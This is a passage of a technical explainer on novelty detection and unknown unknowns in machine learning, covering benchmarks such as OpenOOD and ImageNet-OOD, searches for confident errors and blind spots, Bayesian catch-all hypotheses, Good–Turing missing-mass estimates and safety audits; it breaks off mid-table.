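It becomes useful under the stronger assumption that the novel region is always more than a known distance τ from the familiar one. Every input within τ of a training example is then safe to accept. If τ is 2 and the training examples are 3, 5 and 10, the detector accepts everything from 1 to 7 and from 8 to 12. It flags 7.5, which may well be familiar, but more training examples fill such gaps. This detector uses the nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 1 and τ as the threshold, so the theorem gives distance-based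 detection some support.

A smoothness assumption can replace the assumption of a gap. Hölder continuity limits how fast a density can change, so that its values at two points a distance *d* apart differ by at most *Cd*^γ. For example, if *C* and γ are both 1 and the density of novel inputs is zero throughout the familiar region, that density is at most 0.01 anywhere within 0.01 of a familiar point. Small balls around the training examples therefore contain few novel inputs. If the density of familiar inputs is smooth instead, the learner can estimate it and accept the regions where it is high enough.

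The table lists the results for each assumption. A bounded region has a known limit on its width, and a convex region has no dents or holes.

| Assumption | Enough examples eventually? | Number known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Regions more than τ apart | Yes | Only if the familiar region is bounded |
| No overlap, one density smooth | Yes | Only if the familiar region is bounded |
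| No overlap, familiar region convex | No | No |
| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No |

The last two rows apply in two or more dimensions. Convexity alone is not enough because almost all the familiar inputs might lie on the edge of a circle, and a polygon drawn through any number of them leaves out the rest of the edge.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. Covering a 100-dimensional cube ten times as wide as τ takes more than 10^100 balls of radius τ. The convex case has the same problem because the detector accepts the convex hull of the training examples, and Balestriero and colleagues found almost no test images inside such hulls. A designer must also know τ, or *C* and γ, beforehand, and can't learn from familiar data how close novel inputs will be to it.

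### Why benchmarks look better than the theory

Detectors nevertheless reach AUROCs above 0.9 in many published tests. These results are consistent with the theorems, because a theorem about learnability covers every novel distribution that its assumptions allow, while a benchmark covers only the few that somebody collected. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks may have properties that make detection easier, such as a gap between the familiar and novel regions. If so, benchmark scores measure how detectors perform on those collections but don't limit how badly they could do on others.

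*OpenOOD v1.5* compares nearly 40 methods on the same data. It pairs each of four sets of familiar images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet) with near and far collections of novel images. For CIFAR-10, the near collections are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects, and the far collections contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The researchers removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scenes that overlapped with known classes.

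ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that the researchers could not decide by meaning which collections were near, so they labelled as near the ones on which detectors performed worst. The finding that near novelty is harder to detect on the ImageNet test therefore partly results from how the collections were labelled. In the other tests, too, near and far collections differ in more than their distance in meaning. According to the first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), its near collections differ from the familiar data only by semantic shift, while its far collections also have an obvious covariate shift.

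The table shows AUROCs for four scores. ASH removes many of the features a network computes for an image and rescales the rest before computing the logits. The CIFAR-10 classifier is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet classifier is a ResNet-50.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
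| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the worst of the four on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet, where it beats maximum softmax by 10.5 percentage points for far novelty and 2.2 for near novelty. Its performance falls sharply when the classifier is a vision transformer instead of a ResNet.

Scores drop further when the test includes unusual-looking images of familiar classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* calls this full-spectrum detection, and a detector should accept corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected images of known classes as familiar. The near AUROC of maximum softmax on ImageNet fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other methods also lost more than 10 percentage points. A designer who wants the classifier to handle such images would therefore get far more false alarms than the standard test suggests.

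### A test with less covariate shift

A novel collection often differs from the familiar one in how its images were taken as well as in what they show, and a detector can earn a high score by noticing only the first difference. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a collection to separate the two. They took their images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet's 1,000 classes come, so that both sets went through the same collection process. They then removed classes in several steps:

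1. The 1,000 known classes, together with every broader or narrower category. "Frozen dessert" had to go because "ice cream" is a known class.
2. All living things, because the categories are inconsistent. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, for example, but the database doesn't list cattle under it.
3. Classes that a broader reading of the known ones would include. A classifier of dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned animals and vehicles, which makes it unclear whether a cat is novel.
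4. Classes that people can't reliably tell from a known one in a photograph, such as violas and violins.

The last step took 20 hours of manual selection, followed by a six-hour check for mislabelled images. The finished dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

The table gives average AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. OpenImage-O is one of the far collections in *OpenOOD v1.5*. In the last column, sketches of known classes are the familiar data and ImageNet-OOD is the novel data.

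| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Sketches / ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH improves on maximum softmax by 5.5 percentage points. On ImageNet-OOD, it does slightly worse than maximum softmax, and none of the eight newer scores tested improves on that baseline by even one point. The values below 0.5 in the last column mean detectors usually score a sketch of a known class as more novel than a photograph of an unknown one.

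Small changes in appearance can change a detector's score substantially. ReAct scored one photograph of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. The classifier still labeled a zoomed-in version correctly with 98% confidence, but ReAct scored that version as more familiar than only 61.4% of them. Part of what a detector responds to is present before any training. Networks with random weights, which have no familiar data, also tended to give blurred images high novelty scores and noisy images low ones, though they performed close to chance on ImageNet-OOD.

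Yang and colleagues also tested how well each score separated correctly classified images from both novel images and misclassified familiar ones. Maximum softmax had an AUROC of 0.869 and the maximum logit 0.841. The two scores ranked the novel images almost identically, and the maximum logit's small gain in the ordinary test came from making misclassified familiar images look more familiar. That raises the AUROC in the ordinary test but makes a safety monitor worse, which supports Guerin and colleagues' argument for judging monitors by the wrong predictions they discard.

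These results have limits. All 13 networks were convolutional and trained only on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that models with broader pretraining were much better at detection on the same images. Excluding living things also removes many of the closest lookalikes, such as related species.

### How training and tuning change the rankings

Many detectors have settings to tune, and researchers once tuned them on the same novel images they used for testing. *OpenOOD v1.5* provides separate novel images for tuning, with classes that don't appear in the test. But for ImageNet these images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test collections, so tuning can still adapt a detector to that collection's style. In practice, a designer may not know the classes or the style of the novel images a detector will encounter.

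Training on outliers has a similar effect. For CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had the highest AUROC of any method on near novelty, 0.883, compared with 0.803 for maximum softmax without outliers. Its training outliers resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets, though the classes were different. On far novelty, outlier exposure reached only 0.814, and several methods that used no outliers did better.

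Detection performance also depends on how the classifier was trained. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near AUROC on ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822, the highest in the benchmark, although its inventors didn't design it for detection. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently, and found that no detector was best on all of them.

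Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier look for a pattern in these changes by sorting novel collections into near, middle and far groups, based on their distance from the familiar data in CLIP's features. House numbers are in the middle group for CIFAR classifiers but in the far group for a Tiny ImageNet classifier. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near novelty, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as novelty increased. With fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the leading scores measured how poorly a simple model of the familiar features reconstructed an input's features.

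They then tried to choose detectors for a new classifier without using any novel data. Their method uses eight measurements of the classifier's features on its training data, such as how tightly each class clusters around its mean, to predict a shortlist of detectors. They fitted it to one type of convolutional network and applied it to another. The best detector on the shortlist came much closer to the best one available than any single fixed choice did, reducing the average shortfall by 55% to 80%. But a designer who has no novel examples can't tell which detector on the shortlist is best.

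## Why unknown unknowns escape methods built for known gaps

A known unknown is a gap that a system reveals through its own signals, such as low confidence, a large distance from the training data, or disagreement between models. An unknown unknown produces no such signal. Researchers use the term both for errors made with high confidence and for possibilities missing from all the hypotheses a system can consider.

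### Confident errors and missing possibilities

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost) brought Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns" into this research, using it for cases where a model is confident but wrong. The standard illustration comes from *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016). Suppose a classifier's training images show black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier can learn to use colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It will then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

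In this case, the correct label, "dog", was one of the two classes. The problem is different when a cat-dog classifier receives an image of an airplane, because neither class is correct. If the classifier gives each class 50%, its low confidence still marks the image as suspicious.

Whether an error counts as confident depends on the detector's threshold. Lakkaraju and colleagues set theirs at 65%, so a white dog labelled "cat" with 70% confidence is an unknown unknown. With a threshold of 75%, the same error would be a known unknown.

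Whether an input is an unknown unknown also depends on the model. In *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, Galici, Käser and colleagues (2022) used students' activity on a course's videos and quizzes to predict who would fail it. They counted a prediction as confident if it put the probability of failing at 75% or more, or at 25% or less. In three university courses, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was about as accurate as a neural network. But the neural network was confidently wrong more often, while the random forest was more often unsure. The same student could therefore be an unknown unknown for one model and a known unknown for the other.

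Language models have a similar problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors that a model repeats every time it answers a question, which semantic entropy can't detect because the answers agree. All four types of detector tested performed very poorly on these errors. Different models often make different consistent errors, and adding evidence from a second model's internal activity improved detection significantly. The study also found that inconsistent errors become much rarer in larger models, while consistent ones stay as common or become more so, which means a larger share of the remaining errors are hard to detect.

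### How a novel input gets a familiar score

The white dog suggests a general argument for why such errors escape detection:

1. A novelty score depends only on the distinctions a system retained from familiar data.
2. Training can discard distinctions that the task didn't need.
3. Some novel inputs differ from familiar ones only in the discarded distinctions.
4. The scores of these inputs therefore look familiar.
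5. Methods that look for problems only where scores are suspicious pass these inputs by.

If a network's features record only colour, for example, a white dog and a white cat have the same features and so get the same novelty score, whatever the formula.

Two common methods depend on low confidence scores. In abstention, a model refuses to answer when its confidence is low. In active learning, people label selected examples, usually the ones the model is least certain about. Attenberg and colleagues accept that active learning improves models by correcting near misses, but it avoids the examples a model is certain about, which include all of its confident errors.

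The argument is valid, but its premises don't hold for every system. The claim about retained distinctions doesn't apply to a detector that works on the raw input. A density model trained on the same photographs could in principle flag the white dog, because none of them show that shape in that colour. In practice, such models miss some unfamiliar inputs, such as smooth images.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested a simple detector that described each image by the small patches it contained and looked for confident errors among the images farthest from the training data. It was less effective than their own search method, which had no access to the training data. Raw inputs contain more information than a classifier's features, but a distance between inputs gives no extra weight to the useful information.

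Training can discard distinctions, but it does not necessarily do so. Broad pretraining makes this less likely, because a network that has seen dogs of every colour cannot rely on colour to recognise them and is more likely to represent other features, such as noses. In the earlier experiments on shared features, larger pretrained models reduced the overlap but did not eliminate it.

Pretraining also brings in outside information before anyone knows which inputs will be novel, but it helps only with distinctions that the pretraining data contain. Even when a network retains a distinction, its novelty score can barely use it. In the Mahalanobis distance, for example, irrelevant directions can hide a useful one. Inputs can therefore escape a detector even when their features differ from those of familiar inputs, which makes the problem more common than the argument implies.

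Where a system is used affects how many novel inputs differ from familiar ones only in distinctions the system has discarded. A real white dog may also wear a collar or stand in a park, and the classifier may have retained information about either. An independent sensor can supply a distinction that images lack. For example, a microphone would distinguish a barking white dog from a cat, while a second camera would record the same white fur.

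The argument is strongest when the input lacks the decisive information. Galici and colleagues invent a mathematics course whose past students mostly had strong prior knowledge. Those students needed little time on the videos, so the model learned that little viewing time predicts success. A new student watches few videos because the material is too hard. The model confidently predicts a pass, the teachers don't intervene, and the student fails. Prior knowledge was never recorded, so even a detector with access to every click can't distinguish this student from a successful one.

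Galici and colleagues doubt that a second model could identify the first model's confident errors. They argue that if it could, designers could use it to improve the first model, and that if the necessary knowledge is missing, both models lack it. Their data partly support this view. A regression using students' behaviour, gender and origin explained fairly little of the difference between confident errors and other predictions. But the objection is too broad if it applies to every second model, because separately trained language models do make different errors. A second model can help if it has learned something the first has not, but not if neither has access to the deciding fact.

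Missing information can also hide a whole class inside the training data. *Exploratory machine learning with unknown unknowns* considers datasets in which people labeled examples of an unknown class as a known one because the recorded features did not show the difference. For instance, two diseases might look identical on an X-ray, so every patient with the rarer disease is labeled as having the more common one. The paper proposes adding new features, such as a blood test.

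The argument shows that each detector misses the novel inputs it can't distinguish from familiar ones using the information it has, but not that any input escapes every possible detector. Finding the missed inputs requires information from outside the system, such as a new measurement or a person who knows the right answer.

### Paying people to beat the machine

The simplest way to bring in outside information is to have people check a random sample of a system's answers. This is slow when the important errors are rare. Attenberg and colleagues worked with a classifier that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which made up less than 0.1% of all pages. Suppose the classifier is right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the classifier misses one. People would have to inspect all 20,000 pages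 to find it, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had flagged.

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid online workers to find pages that would fool the classifier. Trusted reviewers then judged whether each submitted page really contained hate speech. The reward started as a cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error, but the researchers had to change the design several times:

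- Workers had to wait minutes or hours for a reviewer's decision, so they couldn't learn what worked. The researchers began showing them the classifier's answer immediately.
- Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and claimed that the classifier was wrong. The researchers split the work into two tasks, one for each direction of error, and could reject irrelevant submissions quickly.
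- A fixed reward gave workers no reason to prefer serious errors. The researchers made it proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, so only an error made with almost complete confidence earned the full 50 cents.

In a standard quality check, used for comparison, people inspected equal numbers of random pages from each range of classifier confidence. The hate speech classifier misclassified 27% of the workers' submissions, compared with 9% of the pages in the standard check. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the rates were more than 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, while the standard check mostly found pages the classifier had only narrowly misjudged.

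These rates may overstate the workers' efficiency. Workers could see the classifier's answer before they submitted a page, so the rates leave out pages they tried and dropped. The difference in severity is better evidence, because near misses would have earned them little.

Attenberg and colleagues also trained a new model to separate the two directions of error among the errors the workers found. It did this well, which suggests that the errors formed patterns. Models trained on the errors the workers found did poorly on those from the standard check, and vice versa, so the two methods were finding different problems. But some of the pattern may come from the workers, since someone who has earned 50 cents for one kind of page is likely to look for more like it.

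People can search more effectively if they know how a model makes its confident predictions. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* learns simple rules that approximate those predictions, then asks workers to find an example that contradicts a rule. For the cat-dog classifier, one rule might be "if the animal is white, it is a cat", so a worker would look for a white dog.

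### Searching groups of similar inputs

Lakkaraju and colleagues reversed the division of labour. An algorithm chooses which inputs to check, and a person only supplies the correct labels. It needs no access to the model's workings or its training data, and follows four steps:

1. **Collect.** Choose a class for which errors are costly, such as "cat", and gather all the inputs that the model assigned to it with more than 65% confidence.
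2. **Partition.** Divide these inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence. Each group has a short description, such as the image patches its members share.
3. **Sample.** Draw one input from each group and ask a person for its label.
4. **Explore.** Repeatedly choose the most promising group, draw another input from it and ask for the label, until the budget runs out.

The last step is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play. The gambler wants to use the machine that has paid best so far but also to learn about the others. Here each group is a machine, and an error is a payout. Finding an error earns 1, and every label has a cost, which was 0.2 for each image. The algorithm picks the group with the highest value of

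average reward + √(2 log *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of labels from that group and *N* is the number from all groups. Suppose 4 of 8 labels from one group revealed errors, as did 1 of 2 from another. Both groups have an average reward of 0.3. The second term is 0.76 for the group with eight labels and 1.52 for the group with two, so the algorithm tries the less explored group next.

A group also changes as the search uses it up, because the algorithm never draws the same input twice. Older results therefore count for less in both *n* and the average. A result's weight is the number of inputs left in its group now, divided by the number left when the result came in. If the group had 40 images left when the result came in and has 20 now, the result's weight is 0.5.

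The method assumes that confident errors cluster together, as images of white dogs do, and that the available features can describe those clusters, even though the model failed to use them. The method could find the white dogs because an image contains their noses as well as their colour. It would do no better than random search at finding the struggling mathematics student, whose records look like a successful student's.

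In the image experiment, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained classifiers on black dogs and on cats of other colours. Their search method used many labels on groups of white Chihuahuas and brown dogs, and few on a group of white cats, which the classifier had learned to label correctly. The researchers measured regret, how far a search's reward fell short of the maximum possible. Their method had lower regret than random sampling, checking the least confident predictions, or checking the images farthest from the training data.

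The researchers created the colour bias themselves, which made the clusters unusually clear. The search also covers only inputs that somebody has already collected. If the collection contains no white dogs, the algorithm can't find one, whereas a paid worker could look for a photograph of one.

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, argue that a search for unknown unknowns should look for overconfidence, where errors are more common than the model's confidence implies, rather than simply for errors. If a model's confidence is accurate, 35% of its predictions at 65% confidence will be wrong, so finding those errors shows only that the model works as expected.

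Their measure divides the number of errors found by the number expected. If a search checks 100 predictions, each made with 90% confidence, about 10 errors are expected, so finding 30 gives a ratio of 3. Their own search rewards errors more when they were made with higher confidence, and encourages variety by penalising the average distance from each input to the nearest error already found.

One study compared four searches on four datasets. On two sets of film-related sentences, where overconfidence was greatest just above the 65% threshold, all four had similar ratios. On photographs of cats and dogs, the median ratio for the study's own search was 1.6 times that of the bandit method, which did no better than checking the least confident predictions above the threshold. This contrasts with the result of Lakkaraju and colleagues, but the classifier, the missing animals (black cats) and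 the measure all differed. Neither result shows that one search is best everywhere.

The objection also improves the definition of a confident error. A model's confidence can still be accurate if it labels a single white dog "cat" with 90% confidence, because one in ten such predictions should be wrong, but not if it labels every dog in a group of white dogs that way.

### Testing searches on known blind spots

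Later researchers look directly for such groups, which they call blind spots. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blind spot as a set of images that fit one meaningful description and on which a classifier does much worse than on the rest. Discovery methods take labelled images, group them by their features and return the groups on which the classifier seems to do badly.

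Evaluating such a method is difficult because nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's blind spots. The error rate of the returned groups can also mislead. If a classifier correctly labels 90% of photographs of zebras with people, a method that returns only the other 10% makes it look as if the classifier fails on all such photographs.

Plumb and colleagues therefore created blind spots on purpose. They generated simple images of coloured shapes and trained classifiers to detect whether a square was present, but mislabelled certain kinds of training images, such as those with both a square and a circle. They repeated this for 100 combinations of images and blind spots, then did something similar with real photographs. The table gives the average share of a classifier's blind spots that each method found.

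| Method | Synthetic images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, reduces each image's features to a point on a flat map and then groups the points. The drop on real photographs is larger than it looks, because the researchers used a looser standard for a discovery there. The groups assigned to a blind spot had to cover 80% of it on synthetic images, but only 50% on photographs.

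Every method found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had more of them. Most were also worse at finding narrow blind spots, which contain fewer images. Real classifiers probably have many blind spots, some of them narrow, so these trends are discouraging. Plumb and colleagues don't know whether blind spots made with wrong labels behave like those that arise naturally.

Correctly labelling the errors already found and training on them fixes only similar errors. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) tried to reach other errors too. They showed confident errors by small language models to people or to a larger language model, GPT-3.5, and asked for a general reason for each error, then for a different possible reason. They wrote new training examples to match both kinds of explanation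 and retrained the small models.

Examples from GPT-3.5 reduced confident errors by 22.37% on average, and examples written by people reduced them by 15.78%. These averages give more weight to tests with many errors. If each of the 12 tests counts equally, the reductions calculated from the published counts are about 23% for GPT-3.5's examples and 22% for people's, compared with about 8% for correcting known errors alone. Results varied greatly by task. Human examples removed 56% of the confident errors in one test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, but increased them by 5% in a test of whether a passage answers a question, a task that several participants had misunderstood.

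People sometimes noticed things that GPT-3.5 missed. One person recognised that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference. But the human examples cost $1,072, compared with $46 for the model's.

Most of this evidence concerns deliberate attacks. Lippmann and colleagues counted errors on texts that a program had altered to fool the small models, such as by replacing words with near synonyms. The reductions therefore don't show how many errors on ordinary text the new examples would prevent. In these tests, the researchers also had no list of the models' true blind spots, so they could only infer that the explanations had reached new ones.

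### Possibilities that nobody has listed

These searches depend on a person being able to recognise the right answer once they see the input. A possibility missing from every hypothesis is harder to handle, because perhaps nobody knows what to look for. Bayesian reasoning, for example, divides a total probability of 1 among a set of hypotheses, then changes the shares as evidence arrives. A hypothesis outside the set has no share, and no evidence can give it one.

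The usual remedy is a catch-all hypothesis, which says that something not on the list is true. A doctor who suspects a cold or flu might give "something else" a probability of 1%. But to update that 1%, Bayes' rule also needs the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. For hypotheses *H*₁, …, *H*ₙ, a catch-all *C* and evidence *E*, the rule is

*P*(*C* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *C*)*P*(*C*) / (*P*(*E* | *C*)*P*(*C*) + Σᵢ *P*(*E* | *H*ᵢ)*P*(*H*ᵢ))

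A doctor can predict certain symptoms from flu, but none in particular from "something else". Suppose the doctor starts with probabilities of 59.4% for a cold, 39.6% for flu and 1% for something else. The patient then develops a rash, which has a probability of 0.1% with a cold and 0.2% with flu. The doctor has to guess the probability of the rash with something else, and the table shows how the result depends on that guess.

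| Probability of the rash if it is something else | New probability of something else |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 50% | 78% |

In every row, flu is now a third more probable than a cold. The doctor can therefore compare the listed diseases without deciding what "something else" predicts, but can't say how probable any of them is. If "something else" consisted only of known diseases, the doctor could average over their symptoms, but no such average exists for diseases nobody has thought of.

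Novelty detection has the same structure. In the earlier formula for the probability that an input is novel, the share of novel inputs π is the prior probability of a catch-all hypothesis, and their density *q*(*x*) is the likelihood of an input under that hypothesis. Low-density detectors and outlier exposure amount to different guesses about *q*. A Bayesian neural network whose only classes are cats and dogs has no catch-all.

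Another line of work, in economics and philosophy, concerns what to believe after a new possibility comes to light. The best-known proposal is reverse Bayesianism, which Karni and Vierø introduced in 2013. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, the relative probabilities of any two earlier events *E* and *F* should stay the same:

*P*₁(*E*) / *P*₁(*F*) = *P*₀(*E*) / *P*₀(*F*)

Here *P*₀ is the probability before the discovery and *P*₁ the probability after it. Suppose a doctor assigns a probability of 60% to a cold and 40% to flu, then hears of a third disease and assigns it 10%. The first two fall to 54% and 36%, so a cold is still one and a half times as probable as flu. This is the reverse of ordinary updating, which rules out possibilities and scales up the rest. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so the doctor has to choose the 10% on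 other grounds.

The rule is harder to apply than it looks because people often become aware of a possibility through an event that is also evidence. A doctor who hears of a new disease because of an outbreak nearby learns both that the disease exists and that it is close. *Unforeseen Evidence* therefore separates the growth in awareness from ordinary updating on the evidence. A change in the relative probability of a cold and flu may come from the updating alone.

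Halpern and Piermont argue in *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) that becoming aware of something can change a person's beliefs even if they learn nothing else. For example, a mathematician who first hears of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, may change both how they try to prove things and what they believe is true. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also deny that rationality generally requires reverse Bayesianism.

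Suppose someone who has seen only black dogs notices a white animal in the distance and gives "cat" 95% and "dog" 5%. On learning that some dogs are white, this person should give "dog" a higher probability relative to "cat". If "dog" originally meant any dog, this change breaks the rule that the old ratio of 19 to 1 must stay the same. If it meant only the kinds of dog the person knew about, a white dog is a new possibility and the old ratio can stay. The rule's result therefore depends on how someone describes the beliefs they held before learning that some dogs are white.

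Another difficulty arises when someone else chooses which possibilities to reveal. If a supplier mentions a production cost that a buyer had never considered, the buyer should ask why the supplier mentioned it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) accounts for this by applying reverse Bayesianism only to the kinds of supplier that the buyer can't rule out after the disclosure.

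All these rules apply after a new possibility has been discovered. Preparing for one beforehand requires beliefs about one's own unawareness. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) reports that Karni and Vierø extended their theory to include such beliefs in 2017, and that Vierø developed it further in 2021 and 2023. Their extension covers the discovery of new outcomes, whereas *Predicting the Unpredictable* covers new objects, such as an unfamiliar species in a sample. Such theories can make beliefs about future discoveries consistent with one another, but consistency alone doesn't determine whether the chance that the next object is new should be 1% or 20%.

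## Estimating how much remains unseen

A designer can often use past observations to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. This estimate gives the share of future inputs that will be new, whereas a detector classifies a particular input as new or familiar. Designers need both, because the share of new inputs largely determines what fraction of the detector's alarms are correct.

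### Counting the kinds seen once

The missing mass is the probability that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen. The best-known way to estimate it came out of Alan Turing and Irving Good's wartime work on the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. If *N*₁ kinds appear exactly once among *n* observations, the Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ *N*₁ / *n*

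Suppose a company records 10,000 events its cars encounter and sorts them into kinds. If 37 kinds appear exactly once, the probability that the next event is a new kind is about 37/10,000, or 0.37%. This estimate is the same whether the other 9,963 events belong to 50 kinds or 500.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) derives the estimate by leaving out one event at a time and checking whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. This is true of 37 of the 10,000 events, the ones that are the only event of their kind. If the events are independent draws from one source, any of them could equally well have come last, so 0.37% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the latest event is new.

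The algebra confirms this. A kind with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* observations with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives the average value of the estimate:

average of *N*₁/*n* = Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1)

The right-hand side is also the average missing mass after *n* − 1 observations, because each kind contributes its probability *p* if it does not appear in them. So the estimate is, on average, slightly too high for *n* observations, by at most 1/*n*, which is 0.01 percentage points here.

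Good–Turing uses only how often the known kinds occurred, so it needs no description of the unseen ones. A catch-all hypothesis, by contrast, needs a guess about what "something else" would look like. In Good–Turing, kinds seen once stand in for kinds that were just rare enough to be missed. The method therefore estimates only the total probability of the unseen kinds. The 0.37% could be split among four kinds or 4,000, and most results about the missing mass don't give the probability of any single one.

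Geneticists use estimates of the total unseen to decide how many more genomes to sequence, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). For a novelty detector, such an estimate can supply π, the share of inputs that are novel, which designers otherwise rarely know.

### How far off the estimate can be

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, collect bounds on the estimate's error that hold whatever the source of the observations. With 10,000 observations, the missing mass lies within about 5 percentage points of the estimate with 95% confidence, which is a very weak guarantee when the estimate is 0.37%. The typical error is much smaller. If rare kinds appear independently, a count of 37 has a standard deviation of about 6, which changes the estimate by 0.06 percentage points.

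An error in the estimate can be small in percentage points but large relative to the missing mass itself. If no kind appears exactly once, the estimated missing mass is zero. Yet a kind with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be absent from 10,000 observations about 90% of the time, and that kind might be the one that matters. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cautions against assuming that the missing mass is zero, and reports a proof that no estimator becomes proportionally accurate for every source, however much data it uses.

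### Random audits

Good–Turing counts kinds, so it doesn't cover errors on kinds the system already knows, such as the white dog that a classifier confidently labels "cat". A random audit can find these errors by checking a random sample of the system's answers against the truth. Because the auditor ignores the system's confidence and novelty scores when choosing answers, the audit can find errors that those scores don't flag.

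If the error rate is ε, the chance that *n* independent checks find no error is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*n*ε)

If a system's error rate is ε, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* checks falls to 5% when *n*ε is about 3. After *n* checks without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 3/*n*, since a higher rate would produce at least one error more than 95% of the time. Drug regulators require this "rule of three" for side effects that no trial participant had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, the rate of seizures could still be as high as 1 in 500.

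The same formula shows how large an audit must be. To have a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs once in 2,000 cases, an auditor needs about 6,000 checks. With 2,000 checks, the chance is only 63%. The limit is much weaker for a subgroup than for the whole. If 1% of the 6,000 cases come from night-time driving, the audit includes only 60 of them, and the error rate at night could be as high as 5%.

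Attenberg and colleagues showed that paying people to fool a classifier finds errors faster. This can't replace a random audit, though, because nobody knows what share of ordinary inputs those errors represent. But DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out that random testing may use almost its whole budget on safe cases.

One remedy is to test risky cases more heavily and then correct for how rare they are. If all the errors fall in one tenth of the inputs, 600 checks there are as informative as 6,000 spread over all inputs. But this requires knowing which tenth to test, and errors that no signal flags may lie in the other nine tenths.

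### Unknown hazards on the road

The safety standard ISO 21448 makes estimating unseen cases part of a car company's job. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise because a system is inadequate for a situation even though no part has broken. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios into four classes, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to minimise the unknown and hazardous class.

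A company can assess known hazards one by one. For unknown hazards, the standard calls for statistical testing to show that the risk is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). The standard suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk, but it doesn't give figures for how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur.

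Test driving alone is a slow way to show that a car is safe. By the rule of three, a company would need 300 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that its car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles. If the company changes the software halfway through, the earlier miles count in full only if the change made nothing worse.

Philip Koopman argues that even a very long test may leave most hazards undiscovered. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined two worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, one with 100 kinds of surprise and the other with 100,000. The table shows the result of a billion miles of testing in each, with the Good–Turing figures calculated from Koopman's assumptions.

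| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
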